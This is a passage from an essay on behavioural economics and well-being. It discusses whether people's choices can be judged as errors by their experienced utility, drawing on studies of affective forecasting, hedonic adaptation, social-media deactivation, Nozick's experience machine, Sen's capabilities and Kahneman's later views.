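| Before the crisps | 74.6 | 115.4 | 96.9 | 94.4 |
| After the crisps | 48.8 | 101.8 | 102.3 | 114.0 |
| In the room throughout | 56.2 | 90.2 | 82.2 | 72.2 |

Forecasters expected comparison with chocolate to make the crisps less enjoyable and comparison with sardines to make them more enjoyable. People who ate the crisps enjoyed them about equally in both cases. Morewedge and colleagues think that eating takes up the attention needed to make the comparison, whereas imagining eating leaves enough attention for it. In a further experiment with 119 students, forecasters expected to like the crisps more after sardines than after chocolate, but expected no such difference between a worse and a better brand of crisps.

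The experiments were small. The third had 45 students in four groups, so each average comes from about 11 people. The ratings varied enough that the eaters could have enjoyed the crisps up to about 20 millimetres more next to the worse foods. This would be less than the 34 millimetres forecasters predicted, but it would mean comparison had some effect.

Morewedge and colleagues mention studies in which many people chose a salary of $45,000 where everyone else earned $40,000 over one of $50,000 where everyone else earned $55,000. If comparisons fade once people have the money, those people gave up $5,000 for nothing. But a colleague's higher salary is easier to dwell on than a bar of chocolate across the room, and an employee has years to dwell on it, while crisps last only a few minutes.

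### Choosing too much variety

When people choose several things at once, they tend to choose a wider variety than when they choose them one at a time. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson (1990), students picked snacks for three different days. Of those who picked all three in advance, 64 percent took three different snacks, compared with 9 percent of those who chose each snack on the day. *Is variety the spice of life?* illustrates the usual result with a shopper who buys vanilla yogurts as well as his favourite strawberry ones and has too many vanilla left at the end of the week.

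Researchers call this diversification bias, but the difference alone doesn't show that choosing in advance is worse. The shopper might have enjoyed the change, and people who choose day by day might be stuck in a habit. *Which Is Better* (Read, Antonides and colleagues, 2001) therefore measured enjoyment as well as choice. Participants chose two audio tracks to hear one after the other. Those who chose both at once were more likely to pick a varied set, but participants most liked the sets with little variety.

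Participants picked their own sets, which weakens this evidence. Someone with a strong favourite might play it twice and be delighted, while someone who liked none of the tracks much might pick two different ones and be bored by both. Low enjoyment would then have led to the variety, rather than the reverse. A second experiment by Read and colleagues gives a more direct comparison. People chose among three gambles that differed in their chance of winning and in their expected value, the average payout over many plays. Those who chose several gambles at once took far more of the ones with low expected value and rated their enjoyment lower than people who chose one at a time.

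A likely explanation is that people expect to tire of things faster than they do. Eating the same yogurt three times in an hour would be too much, but a day's break restores the appetite for it. People who choose a week of snacks all at once may imagine eating them closer together than they will. If so, choosing variety is a mistake when the snacks are far apart and may be sensible when they are close together.

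Memory may prevent people from learning that variety reduced their enjoyment. *How Variety Alters Experience* (Brown and Feinberg, 2004) describes experiments by Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999) in which people enjoyed varied sequences of songs less as they listened but remembered them more favourably. The participants hadn't grown tired of their favourite songs, so they didn't need a change. Someone who relies on such a memory will choose variety again, much as the cold-water volunteers chose the longer trial again.

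### Adaptation and the focusing illusion

Many people expect a serious injury to make them permanently miserable and a lottery win to make them permanently happy. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people picture the change and neglect the state that follows it. Becoming paralysed is a tragedy, but a person who has been paralysed for ten years spends much of her time thinking about work, meals and her family. The best-known evidence is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, which compared 22 lottery winners with 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22 others. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners' average happiness was 4.00, hardly higher than the comparison group's 3.82. The accident victims' average was 2.96, which was clearly lower but still above the middle of the scale.

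That study asked for general ratings of happiness. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) used experience sampling to record the moods of 49 patients with kidney failure and 49 healthy people for a week. It found no evidence that the patients were in a worse mood on average, even though they spent hours on dialysis several days a week. The healthy participants had predicted a large difference. The patients might have come to use the rating scale differently, but people rating their mood at the moment have less reason to compare their life with the one they had hoped for.

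Adaptation is often incomplete, so people who expect a lasting effect may be partly right. Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in Germany and Britain before and after they became disabled, and found large drops in life satisfaction that lasted for years. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, although the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Life satisfaction differs from day-to-day experience, so a winner who is more satisfied may still feel much the same as before on an ordinary day.

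The focusing illusion is a related mistake in which people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, including things to which nobody needs to adapt. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, asked nearly 2,000 students in the Midwest and Southern California about satisfaction with life. Some rated their own, and others predicted the rating of a similar student in one of the two regions. Students in both regions reported the same overall satisfaction, but those who made predictions expected Californians to be more satisfied. A question that mentions California brings its weather to mind, while a student who lives there has other concerns, such as coursework and flatmates, and may not think about the weather for days.

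Neither the dialysis study nor the California study followed people through a decision. A Midwesterner who moves to Los Angeles for the sunshine and leaves her friends behind may be making the mistake the students' answers suggest. To find out, researchers would need to record her mood before and after the move and compare it with the moods of similar people who stayed.

### Whether the questions created the error

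Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting, and by 2012 most of them thought that people regularly overestimate how strongly events will affect them. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued that part of this finding came from the wording of the questions. Researchers often asked people how they would feel "in general" after an event such as an election, and most participants took this to mean how they would feel about the election. Afterwards, the researchers asked how they felt in general without mentioning it, and participants reported a mood that also reflected other parts of their lives, such as sleep and work.

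Levine and colleagues ran one study about an election and another about an exam grade. In both, participants predicted and later reported their feelings about the event and their feelings in general. They predicted their feelings about the event accurately, and overestimated only when they predicted their general feelings and later reported these without a reminder of the event. Explaining the question more clearly reduced the overestimation.

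Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* that Levine and colleagues had overlooked evidence against their claim and that their analysis of earlier research was flawed. In a rejoinder, Levine and colleagues compared the bias to Schrödinger's cat, both dead and alive, because it appeared or not depending on which feeling researchers asked about.

In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) asked more than 600 students waiting for exam grades and about 700 Americans awaiting the 2016 presidential election to predict how they would feel afterwards. Participants predicted the intensity of their emotion fairly well, but were worse at predicting how often they would feel it and their overall mood. They also overestimated the event's effect on their mood more as time passed.

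The remaining error is the important one for the experienced-utility test. Suppose a student correctly predicts that a bad grade will feel like −4 whenever she thinks about it. She expects to think about it for ten hours over the following fortnight, a total of −40, but does so for only two, a total of −8. She has therefore overestimated the total loss of utility fivefold. If she gives up a fortnight of evenings with friends to avoid that grade, the ordinary wording of a forecasting question has little to do with her mistake.

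The studies of crisps and audio tracks have fewer problems of this kind because the researchers asked about a specific food or set of tracks. The criticism applies most to studies in which people predict their general happiness after a major event.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson hold that wanting and enjoyment depend on partly separate systems in the brain. They use "liking" for the pleasure of a reward and "wanting", or incentive salience, for how strongly a reward or a reminder of it attracts attention and effort. People can want a reward in this sense without expecting to enjoy it at all. A smoker who sees a lighter may reach for a cigarette while thinking that it will taste foul.

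Wyvell and Berridge (2000) separated wanting from enjoyment in rats. The rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. At other times, they learned that a signal meant free pellets were coming. In the test, the lever produced no sugar, so pleasure from eating could not keep the rats pressing. The researchers injected amphetamine, which increases the activity of the chemical messenger dopamine, into a brain region called the nucleus accumbens. When the signal came on, the injected rats pressed the lever much more than they did without the drug.

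To measure liking, the researchers put sugar solution in the rats' mouths and watched their faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and human infants react in similar ways. The amphetamine made the rats work harder for sugar, but judging by their faces, they did not enjoy it more. Conversely, in earlier experiments, rats that had lost almost all their dopamine would not feed themselves but still licked their lips at sugar.

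Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that addictive drugs make the wanting system more sensitive, so that people can come to want a drug more while enjoying it the same amount or less. The human evidence fits this but is less direct. In 1991, R. J. Lamb and colleagues let five men with a history of heroin use press a lever thousands of times to earn an injection. The men worked for a low dose of morphine even though they reported no more effect from it than from a placebo. Andrew Evans and colleagues (2006) scanned the brains of people with Parkinson's disease who took their dopamine medication compulsively. The more dopamine the medication released, the more patients said they wanted it, but they did not report liking it more.

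Both studies were very small, and a rating scale may miss a faint pleasure that is still worth some effort. In a 2016 review, Eva Pool and colleagues also found that many human studies had measured wanting and liking in similar ways, often by asking how pleasant participants expected a reward to be. That expectation is predicted utility, which is different from both the wanting that Berridge and Robinson describe and the enjoyment that follows.

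Even when someone clearly wants a thing more than she likes it, choosing it isn't necessarily an error, because an unsatisfied craving is unpleasant too. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker five minutes at +1, and resisting it means twenty minutes at −3. Over those twenty minutes, smoking gives her 5 and resisting gives her −60, so smoking is much better for her even though she barely enjoys it. The comparison could reverse over a year if the cravings faded once she quit, and the experienced-utility test would then count continued smoking as the error. To find out, researchers would need to follow her mood through months of withdrawal and recovery, not just through one cigarette.

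### Paying people to leave Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized experiment that measured how much people valued Facebook and how they felt without it. In the autumn of 2018, the researchers recruited American users and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Users had a reason to answer honestly, because anyone who named too high a price could miss an offer they would have gladly accepted. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180.

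The researchers then paid $102 to deactivate to about a third of the 1,661 users who had asked for no more than that, chosen at random. This freed an average of an hour a day, some of which people spent watching television alone or seeing friends and family. At the end, those who had deactivated scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than those who hadn't. This is a small effect. If well-being follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen person who deactivated would score higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 52.5 percent of the time.

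On the face of it, people demanded about $100 to give up Facebook even though it was making them slightly less happy. If they cared only about their own feelings, most should have been willing to quit without being paid. The result therefore looks like a shortfall in total utility. Random assignment rules out the explanation that unhappy people use Facebook more.

The measurements don't quite match what the test requires. The clear improvements came from survey questions about happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, which people answered at the end of the four weeks. Participants also received text messages asking how they felt at that moment. Their replies, which are much closer to instant utility, showed no clear change. Participants also knew whether they had deactivated, and many had probably heard that social media is bad for people, which may have influenced their answers.

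People may also have had reasons to stay on Facebook that had little to do with how they felt. For instance, those who deactivated their accounts knew less about the news afterwards. A woman who uses Facebook to organize a tenants' group may find it irritating and still want $100 to leave for a month, because leaving would let her neighbours down. Her price includes her concern for other people, which an index of her own mood doesn't measure.

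After the four weeks, the researchers asked participants how much they would need to be paid to deactivate for another four. Deactivation reduced this amount by up to 14 percent, and people who had deactivated were still using Facebook about 22 percent less several weeks later. Some may have found that they missed it less than they had predicted, which would mean their forecast was mistaken. Others may have partly lost the habit, and so wanted to use the site less. The results fit both explanations. But a month without Facebook reduced the price only a little, so mistaken forecasts that people correct by trying the alternative can't explain most of it.

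In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied the habit more directly by giving about 2,000 Americans incentives to use their phones less and tools to limit their use. They estimated that people would use social media 31 percent less without self-control problems. The estimate compares what people do with what they would prefer to do. It doesn't measure enjoyment, so it has the same limit as the snack experiment.

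A much larger trial before the 2020 American election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, found similar but smaller effects on mood. People who stayed off Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who stayed off for only the first week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations. Smaller trials have had mixed results. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) combined ten studies of abstinence from social media, with 4,674 participants in total, and found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. An effect as small as the one in the 2020 trial would be hard to detect in a sample of that size.

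The amount people demand to leave a platform may depend partly on whether others stay. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American university students how much money they would need to give up a platform for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. On average, they wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 and $10 to have most students at their university, themselves included, leave at the same time. For such a student, using TikTok need not be an error under the experienced-utility test, because she can't make the other students leave too. However, the Facebook users in 2018 left while their friends stayed, and still reported feeling slightly better.

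## Whether choices should be judged by how they feel

If further experiments proved that most people feel better without Facebook, a woman who keeps her account to organize a tenants' group could accept the result and still deny that she is making a mistake. She would be rejecting the fourth premise of the experienced-utility test, that total utility is the right standard for judging her choice, and more measurements of her mood could not settle that disagreement.

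### The case for feeling

A standard for judging choices must allow for the possibility that some are bad. If whatever a person prefers counts as good for her, she can't choose badly as long as her preferences are consistent and she knows what she is getting. Mitrouchev criticizes much of the theory of experienced utility, but sees its independence from people's choices as its main advantage. For example, a man might spend three hours a day on trains so that he can live in a house with a garden. Every year he turns down a flat near his office, so his preferences are consistent. Unlike his choices, a record of his moods could show whether the evenings in the garden make up for the mornings on the train.

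Instead of judging someone's choice of flat by how it feels, economists could ask what he would prefer if he were well informed and thinking clearly. That standard also allows that his choice may be a mistake, but nobody can observe those preferences. A friend who thinks he should take the flat can easily persuade herself that, with better information, he would agree with her. Reports of feeling are imperfect too, but they come from the person himself.

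Feeling matters to nearly everyone. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, but hardly any deny that agony harms the person who suffers it. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that differed in several aspects of well-being. Happiness was among the aspects that most influenced their choices, along with aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom. This suggests that people care about feeling, but not only about feeling.

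Some defenders of happiness argue that nothing else can affect a person's welfare. They say that each of us lives behind a "veil of experience", and that an event that never affects our experience, even indirectly, can't make our lives better or worse. The blog post *confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) replies with the example of someone who doesn't realize that other people are subtly mocking her. She never feels the mockery, but she and those who care about her still have reason to hope that it doesn't happen.

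The example of the mocked colleague may include hidden effects on her experience. People who mock her may also stop inviting her to lunch, and she would notice that. A cleaner example would hold a person's experience fixed and change only the facts behind it.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave such an example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to her brain, would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She could choose two years of experiences from a large catalogue, then come out briefly to choose the next two. While inside, she would believe that everything was really happening.

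Nozick expected people to refuse a lifetime in the machine. His argument depends on four premises:

1. If only experience mattered, life in the machine would be better than an ordinary life that felt less good.
2. People who understood this, and had no obligations outside, would want to plug in.
3. Most people would not want to plug in.
4. Their refusal shows what they value, and does not come from fear, disbelief or habit.

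It follows that people value something besides experience. Nozick suggested that we want to do certain things as well as experience doing them, and to be a certain kind of person. Someone who has floated in a tank for thirty years is neither brave nor kind, even if she believes she is. He also thought we want contact with a reality that other people didn't design.

Nozick protected the second premise by adding that everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others. The third premise seems true. When Dan Weijers put Nozick's scenario to students, 84 percent said they would not connect. But some gave reasons the scenario rules out, such as worry that the machine would break down, which casts doubt on the fourth premise.

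Felipe De Brigard tested that premise in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine a stranger telling them that, because of a mistake, they have been in an experience machine all along. They can stay connected or return to their real life. He gave different groups different information about that life.

| Real life outside the machine | Would stay connected | Would disconnect |
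|---|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| Not at all like the life they know | 46% | 54% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If the students had cared about reality above everything else, most would have left in all three cases. Even when nothing bad awaited them outside, about half preferred to stay in a life they had just learned was an illusion. De Brigard concluded that people refuse Nozick's offer largely because they don't want to abandon the life they have. Psychologists use the term "status quo bias" for this preference for keeping things as they are.

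The groups were small, and the results don't show that people care only about pleasure either. A rich artist in Monaco presumably has a more pleasant life than the average student, but half of the students turned that life down. They may have been thinking of the parents and friends they would lose. Love for particular people is in one sense a preference for the status quo, but it seems a much better reason to stay than inertia.

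Weijers tried to remove this influence in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). He asked people to choose for a stranger who was already used to both kinds of life. Their answers were fairly evenly divided, and Weijers concluded that the revised story gave no strong evidence for or against the view that only experience matters. Nozick's example therefore proves less than philosophers long supposed. Still, one person who understands the machine and reasonably refuses it is enough to challenge the claim that feeling is the only standard for everybody.

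The example has much less force against the experienced-utility test in the cases where researchers have used it. Keeping a hand in cold water for another thirty seconds doesn't bring a volunteer closer to reality or make him a better person. Kahneman and colleagues also applied their analysis only where a separate judgment had established that feelings were relevant. The test is harder to defend for larger choices. Read gives the example of Vincent van Gogh, who, according to legend, struggled all his life to master his art and got no reward. The sum of his feelings over his life may have been lower than that of an unremarkable but happy man, and he might have chosen the struggle anyway. Read also mentions martyrs, who give up their own well-being for other people, and profiteers, who gain at other people's expense. Adding up only the chooser's own feelings leaves out the effects on other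 people, which matter most in both cases.

### Choosing what one expects to enjoy less

Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones studied how often ordinary people knowingly choose options they expect to make them less happy in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). Their 2,699 respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults interviewed by telephone across the United States, and 633 students at Cornell University. Each considered pairs of options, such as a job paying $80,000 that left time for seven and a half hours of sleep and one paying $140,000 that left time for only six. They then said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

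In more than four cases out of five, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. The exceptions followed a pattern. For example, more people would have taken the higher salary than expected to be happier with it. People's choices also depended on which option they thought would give them a greater sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status, even after the researchers accounted for how happy they expected to be.

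Bad forecasting can't explain the gap between what people chose and what they predicted would make them happier, because each person gave both answers at the same time. Someone who wrongly thinks that money will make her happy should still choose the job she thinks will make her happier. But the choices were hypothetical, and people may be more willing to give up sleep in a questionnaire than in real life.

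Two years later, the same four economists studied a real decision in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* American medical students rank the hospital programmes where they would like to train, and a central system matches them to places. The system gives students little reason to misstate their preferences, and the match shapes several years of their lives. The economists surveyed 561 students after they had submitted their rankings and before they learned their match. The students rated their top programmes for features such as prestige and social life, and predicted how happy and how satisfied with life they would be at each.

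The economists wanted to know how much of one feature students would give up for another, which is what a marginal rate of substitution measures. Two rankings can agree about most programmes and still imply very different trade-offs. Imagine two programmes with these ratings:

| | Prestige | Social life | Score if prestige counts double | Score if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 8 | 3 | 19 | 11 |
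| Programme B | 6 | 6 | 18 | 12 |

A student who gives prestige double weight when she chooses will pick A, but she would be happier at B if prestige and social life contribute equally to her happiness. In the real rankings, too, prestige counted for more in students' choices than in their expected happiness.

Choices and expected happiness still implied different trade-offs when the economists included the students' predictions for their later lives. So the hard early years and later rewards of a prestigious programme don't fully explain the difference. Predicted life satisfaction came closer to the choices than predicted happiness did, but it didn't match them either.

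Most of these gaps seem to result from other goals. The medical students had months to think, and a doctor may want to train at a famous hospital because she will learn to treat rarer diseases there. A father who takes the better-paid job and sleeps less may do it for his children. If he says he expected to be more tired and less cheerful, and would do it again, it is hard to see what mistake he made.

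Some gaps between what people choose and what they expect to enjoy look like mistakes. In 1999, Christopher Hsee described a choice between two free chocolates, a small one shaped like a heart and a larger, more expensive one shaped like a cockroach. Most students chose the cockroach, although most expected to enjoy the heart more. Eating a chocolate doesn't affect anyone's family or sense of purpose, so the students probably followed a rule, such as taking whatever is worth more, that didn't serve them here. A medical student could follow a similar rule about prestige without asking what she wants it for. The survey answers alone can't distinguish her from the student who wants to treat rare diseases.

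### Feelings as signals

Biology gives a different reason to doubt that people should try to feel as good as possible. Kahneman and colleagues describe pleasure as a "go" signal that keeps an animal eating or mating, and pain as a "stop" signal that makes it take its weight off an injured foot. Both signals have to follow the body's needs. Salt tastes better to someone short of sodium, and food stops being pleasant as the stomach fills. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), Kahneman explains duration neglect in the same way. A pain's intensity shows how serious a threat is, he says, while its duration has little evolutionary importance.

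In *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities* (2011), the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson argue that natural selection could have favoured a gap between what people expect to feel and what they later feel. In their model, people can distinguish only a limited number of levels of pleasure, so their feelings guide them better if those levels cover the outcomes they are likely to meet. After a success, the likely outcomes improve and the scale of feeling shifts upwards with them, so an outcome that would once have been delightful feels ordinary.

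This shift creates a problem for anyone who foresees it. Suppose a woman catches four fish a day and could catch eight if she spent a month building a trap. Her pleasure depends on how far her catch exceeds what she is used to. With the trap, she will soon be used to eight fish, and her pleasure will return to zero. If she foresees this, she has no reason to build the trap. If she instead judges eight fish by her present standard, she expects a lasting gain of four and builds it. She ends up with more food, and probably more surviving children, than a neighbour who predicts her own feelings correctly and doesn't build one.

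On this account, decision utility is the woman's estimate before she builds the trap, and experienced utility is what she feels once she has it. Robson and Samuelson show that separating the two can serve reproduction better than using a single utility for both choice and feeling. This may explain why people overestimate how long success will please them, though the model doesn't prove that human feelings evolved this way.

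Robb Rutledge, Nikolina Skandali, Peter Dayan and Raymond Dolan measured how expectations affect happiness from minute to minute in *A Computational and Neural Model of Momentary Subjective Well-Being* (2014). They had 26 people choose repeatedly between a certain amount of money and a gamble. Every few rounds, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. These ratings fitted the equation

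happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ *CR*ⱼ + *w*₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ *EV*ⱼ + *w*₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ *RPE*ⱼ,

where each sum runs over the rounds *j* from 1 to *t*. *CR* is the certain amount, if the person took it. *EV* is the expected value of the gamble, if she gambled. *RPE*, the reward prediction error, is what she won minus that expected value. The weights *w* show how much each part matters, with *w*₀ as her baseline. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older rounds count for less. If γ is 0.6, for instance, a win has only about 8 percent of its original effect five rounds later.

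Recent expectations and surprises explained how happy people were, but total earnings did not. The same pattern held in a smartphone game with 18,420 players.

A gamble that pays *R* contributes

*w*₂*EV* + *w*₃(*R* − *EV*) = *w*₃*R* − (*w*₃ − *w*₂)*EV*

to happiness just after the result. If surprises count for more than expectations, so that *w*₃ is larger than *w*₂, the same payment feels better to someone who expected less. With *w*₂ = 0.4 and *w*₃ = 0.8, winning £2 adds 1.2 if the gamble was worth £1 on average, but only 0.88 if it was worth £1.80.

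A person who keeps getting the better gamble is still happier on average, because good and bad surprises cancel out over many rounds and leave an average contribution of *w*₂*EV*. This is 0.4 for the first gamble and 0.72 for the second. But these were small sums of money over a short time, and the equation may not describe how people respond to a marriage or a career.

This research does not show that feeling is a bad standard for judging choices, even if happiness is a signal. Trying to maximize happiness differs from tampering with a fuel gauge to keep it on full, because nobody suffers when a fuel gauge shows empty. Pain evolved as a warning, but it is bad for the person who feels it even when the warning is useless, as it is for a patient whose doctors already know about the tumour.

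The evolutionary account doesn't support trusting people's desires either. The woman with the fish trap wants eight fish because ancestors with such desires left more descendants, which may not be one of her aims. The account explains how people's desires came to differ from their feelings, but not which of the two she should follow. She may have good reasons to build the trap, such as feeding a sick neighbour, but they aren't part of the model.

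### Contentment in bad conditions

If feelings depend on expectations, people who have learned to expect very little may feel fairly content with it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made this a central objection to judging people's lives by their happiness. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), he describes beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives who take pleasure in small mercies and suppress their suffering because they have to go on living. Sen thinks it would be a serious moral mistake to treat their losses as small just because they have learned to bear them.

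In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Amartya Sen cites a 1944 health survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health in Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the great Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 percent of widows, a particularly deprived group. The widows were very unlikely to have been so much healthier. They had probably learned not to think of their own health as something to complain about.

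The survey covered only health, so it doesn't show how the widows felt from day to day. A hungry woman may call her health good and still feel hungry. Prompting her throughout the day would be a better measure, because it could pick up pain and exhaustion that she leaves out of a general answer. Experienced utility would then be a better guide than her own verdict on her life.

Sen's objection is harder to answer when the contentment is real. Consider a woman whose husband has never let her work or travel. She once minded, but after twenty years she feels calm and cheerful on most days. Leaving would mean a frightening year, after which she would get used to her freedom as she got used to her confinement, so her total utility might be higher if she stayed. Under the experienced-utility test, leaving would then be a mistake. Most people would think this calculation ignores the wrong her husband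 does her and the things she could have done with her life.

Judging her life by her preferences instead of her feelings doesn't remove the problem. She may also have learned over the same twenty years not to want a job, so an economist who respects her choices will still find nothing wrong. Sen concluded that a judgment about how well people live should include what they are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. Examples are being well nourished and being able to appear in public without shame. Capabilities don't depend on what she has learned to feel or want, but someone has to decide which ones matter, and she may disagree with that decision.

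### Neither pleasure nor preference

The philosopher Daniel Hausman also rejects pleasure and preference as definitions of welfare, but he draws a more conservative conclusion for economics. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), he criticizes prominent economists who wanted their discipline to aim at making people happy instead of satisfying their preferences. He objects that "happiness" is ambiguous. A new mother may be exhausted and irritable for most of the day but deeply satisfied with her life, so a policy that improves her mood may not make her more satisfied. He also rejects the view, which he associates with Kahneman and several co-authors, that welfare is the sum of momentary pleasures. One familiar reason to doubt that view is that two lives with the same total pleasure can differ in value depending on how the pleasure is distributed over time.

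Hausman doesn't think that welfare consists in getting what one wants either. A patient may want a drug because she wrongly believes it will cure her, but taking it does her no good. A man may want a stranger's child to recover, but if the child recovers and he never hears of it, his life is no better. Hausman and Michael McPherson argued in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009) that preferences are evidence about welfare, and that they are good evidence when people are choosing for their own benefit, know the relevant facts and judge them well.

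Hausman thinks economists do better to keep preference satisfaction as their measure because the objections to happiness are so serious. This is reasonable where his conditions hold. Someone who has bought the same bread for years, for her own breakfast, probably knows which loaf suits her. But in the cold-water experiment, most students picked the trial they remembered as less unpleasant, and gave little weight to its length even when they knew which trial was longer. Their choices were poor evidence by Hausman's conditions, but the ratings they gave during the trials didn't depend on memory.

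Treating feelings as evidence also weakens the objections from Nozick and Sen, who both show that a person can feel good while her life goes badly. This refutes the view that feeling good is the same as living well, but if feeling good is only a sign of living well, we should expect a few misleading cases, as with any sign. An investigator who knows that a woman's husband controls her movements can give her cheerful mood less weight. However, the investigator can no longer conclude from a low total alone that a choice was wrong, and must first rule out other reasons for the low total.

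### Kahneman's change of view

In the 1990s, Kahneman regarded experience as the reality and people's evaluations of their lives as biased judgments about it. He had changed his mind by the time he published *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

The book distinguishes an experiencing self, who lives through each moment, from a remembering self, who evaluates the past and makes decisions. Kahneman asks readers to imagine a holiday after which all their photographs will disappear and a drug will erase their memories of it. Many people say they would choose a different holiday, and some wouldn't bother to go. He then asks them to imagine a painful operation, without anaesthetic, that they will completely forget. People tend to care surprisingly little about this pain, and Kahneman admits he feels no more pity for his own suffering self than for a stranger.

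Research on goals also influenced Kahneman. Carol Nickerson, Norbert Schwarz, Ed Diener and Kahneman (2003) studied about 12,000 people who had entered elite American colleges in 1976 and had rated how important it was to them to be very well off. About twenty years later, a high income made more difference to satisfaction among those who had wanted one. Kahneman concluded that a concept of well-being can't ignore either what people want for themselves or how they feel as they live, and he proposed a standard that considers both the remembering self and the experiencing self.

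In 2018 Kahneman put more emphasis on satisfaction. He said on *Conversations with Tyler* that he left happiness research partly because people don't try to maximize their experience. In his view, they want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, and memories are all they get to keep. Quartz's *Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don’t really want to be happy* describes this satisfaction as a feeling that builds up as people reach their goals and live in a way they admire. In a 2018 interview with *Haaretz*, quoted by Mitrouchev, Kahneman said he had developed tools for advancing "an asset that I think is important but most people aren't interested in".

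The two standards can diverge widely over unemployment. Frijters (2024), in *Happiness fast and slow?*, reports that a 2010 study by Andreas Knabe and co-authors used the day reconstruction method and found that unemployed people felt as good over a day as employed people. They enjoyed each activity less, but they spent no time at work, which employed people tend not to enjoy. For example, an employed woman whose enjoyment is 3 during eight hours of work and 5 during eight hours of leisure averages 4, the same as an unemployed woman whose enjoyment is 4 during sixteen hours of leisure. Yet unemployment greatly lowers people's satisfaction with their lives, and most unemployed people badly want a job.

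Frijters concludes that day-to-day feelings are a poor predictor of major decisions, though this doesn't mean that the decisions are right. Work brings income, a place among other people and something to be proud of. Taken alone, the averages suggest that many people look for work that will not make their days any better, but it would be strange to tell someone who wants these other things that she is mistaken because her days are already pleasant enough.

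Life satisfaction also has weaknesses as a standard. Frijters points out that people constantly revise the stories they tell about their lives, and media and influencers can manipulate those stories. If the story is all that matters, a government could improve people's lives by misleading them about what has happened. Nozick's machine raises the same difficulty, because a person in the tank who believes she has written a great novel may be thoroughly satisfied with her life.

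Kahneman gave up the goal of maximizing experience largely because people do not want to maximize it. But the experienced-utility test was attractive because it didn't take people's wants as the final authority. The economist Paul Dolan made a similar objection to him in 2022, arguing that people's goals are a doubtful guide to the right measure because people so often misjudge what will make them happy. Dolan added that when he and his colleagues asked a few hundred students at the London School of Economics to choose, 60 percent preferred a high level of life satisfaction and 40 percent preferred to be happy from day to day. Kahneman's claim about what people want therefore fits most of these students, but a large minority chose the standard he had abandoned.

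The gap between the two standards may be smaller than Kahneman thought when he wrote the book. In 2010, he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' evaluations of their lives kept rising with income, while their daily emotions stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. In 2023, Kahneman, Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers re-examined the question using reports people gave in the moment. They found that most people's happiness kept rising with income well beyond that level. It leveled off only among the least happy, at around $100,000.

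By 2022, Kahneman denied that he had replaced happiness with life satisfaction. He said he had given up on happiness as the whole solution, had found no way to reconcile the two measures, and had moved on to other problems. Mitrouchev suggests economists could rebuild the theory around remembered utility or go back to decision utility. Remembered utility seems a poor standard for judging the cold-water experiment, since the students' memories led most of them to choose more pain.

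Some choices can still be wrong under a mixed standard, which counts both how good a person's days are and how satisfied she is with her life. If one job would give a woman more of both than another, choosing the other job is wrong by that standard, however the two are weighted. If one job offers better days and the other more satisfaction, someone has to decide how much weight each gets. An economist could infer the weights from the woman's own choices, but then those choices could not be judged wrong about the trade-off.

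## When a shortfall in experience shows an error

A person can have a bad time without having chosen badly, even where everyone agrees that feeling is what matters. Suppose a nurse drives to work, feels wretched in the traffic every morning, and could take the train instead. Before calling her driving an error, an investigator has to establish four things:

- how the train would feel to this nurse, not just to the people who already take it
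- that the drive is predictably worse, and not just bad this month because of roadworks
- that she has no other reason to drive, such as giving an elderly neighbour a lift
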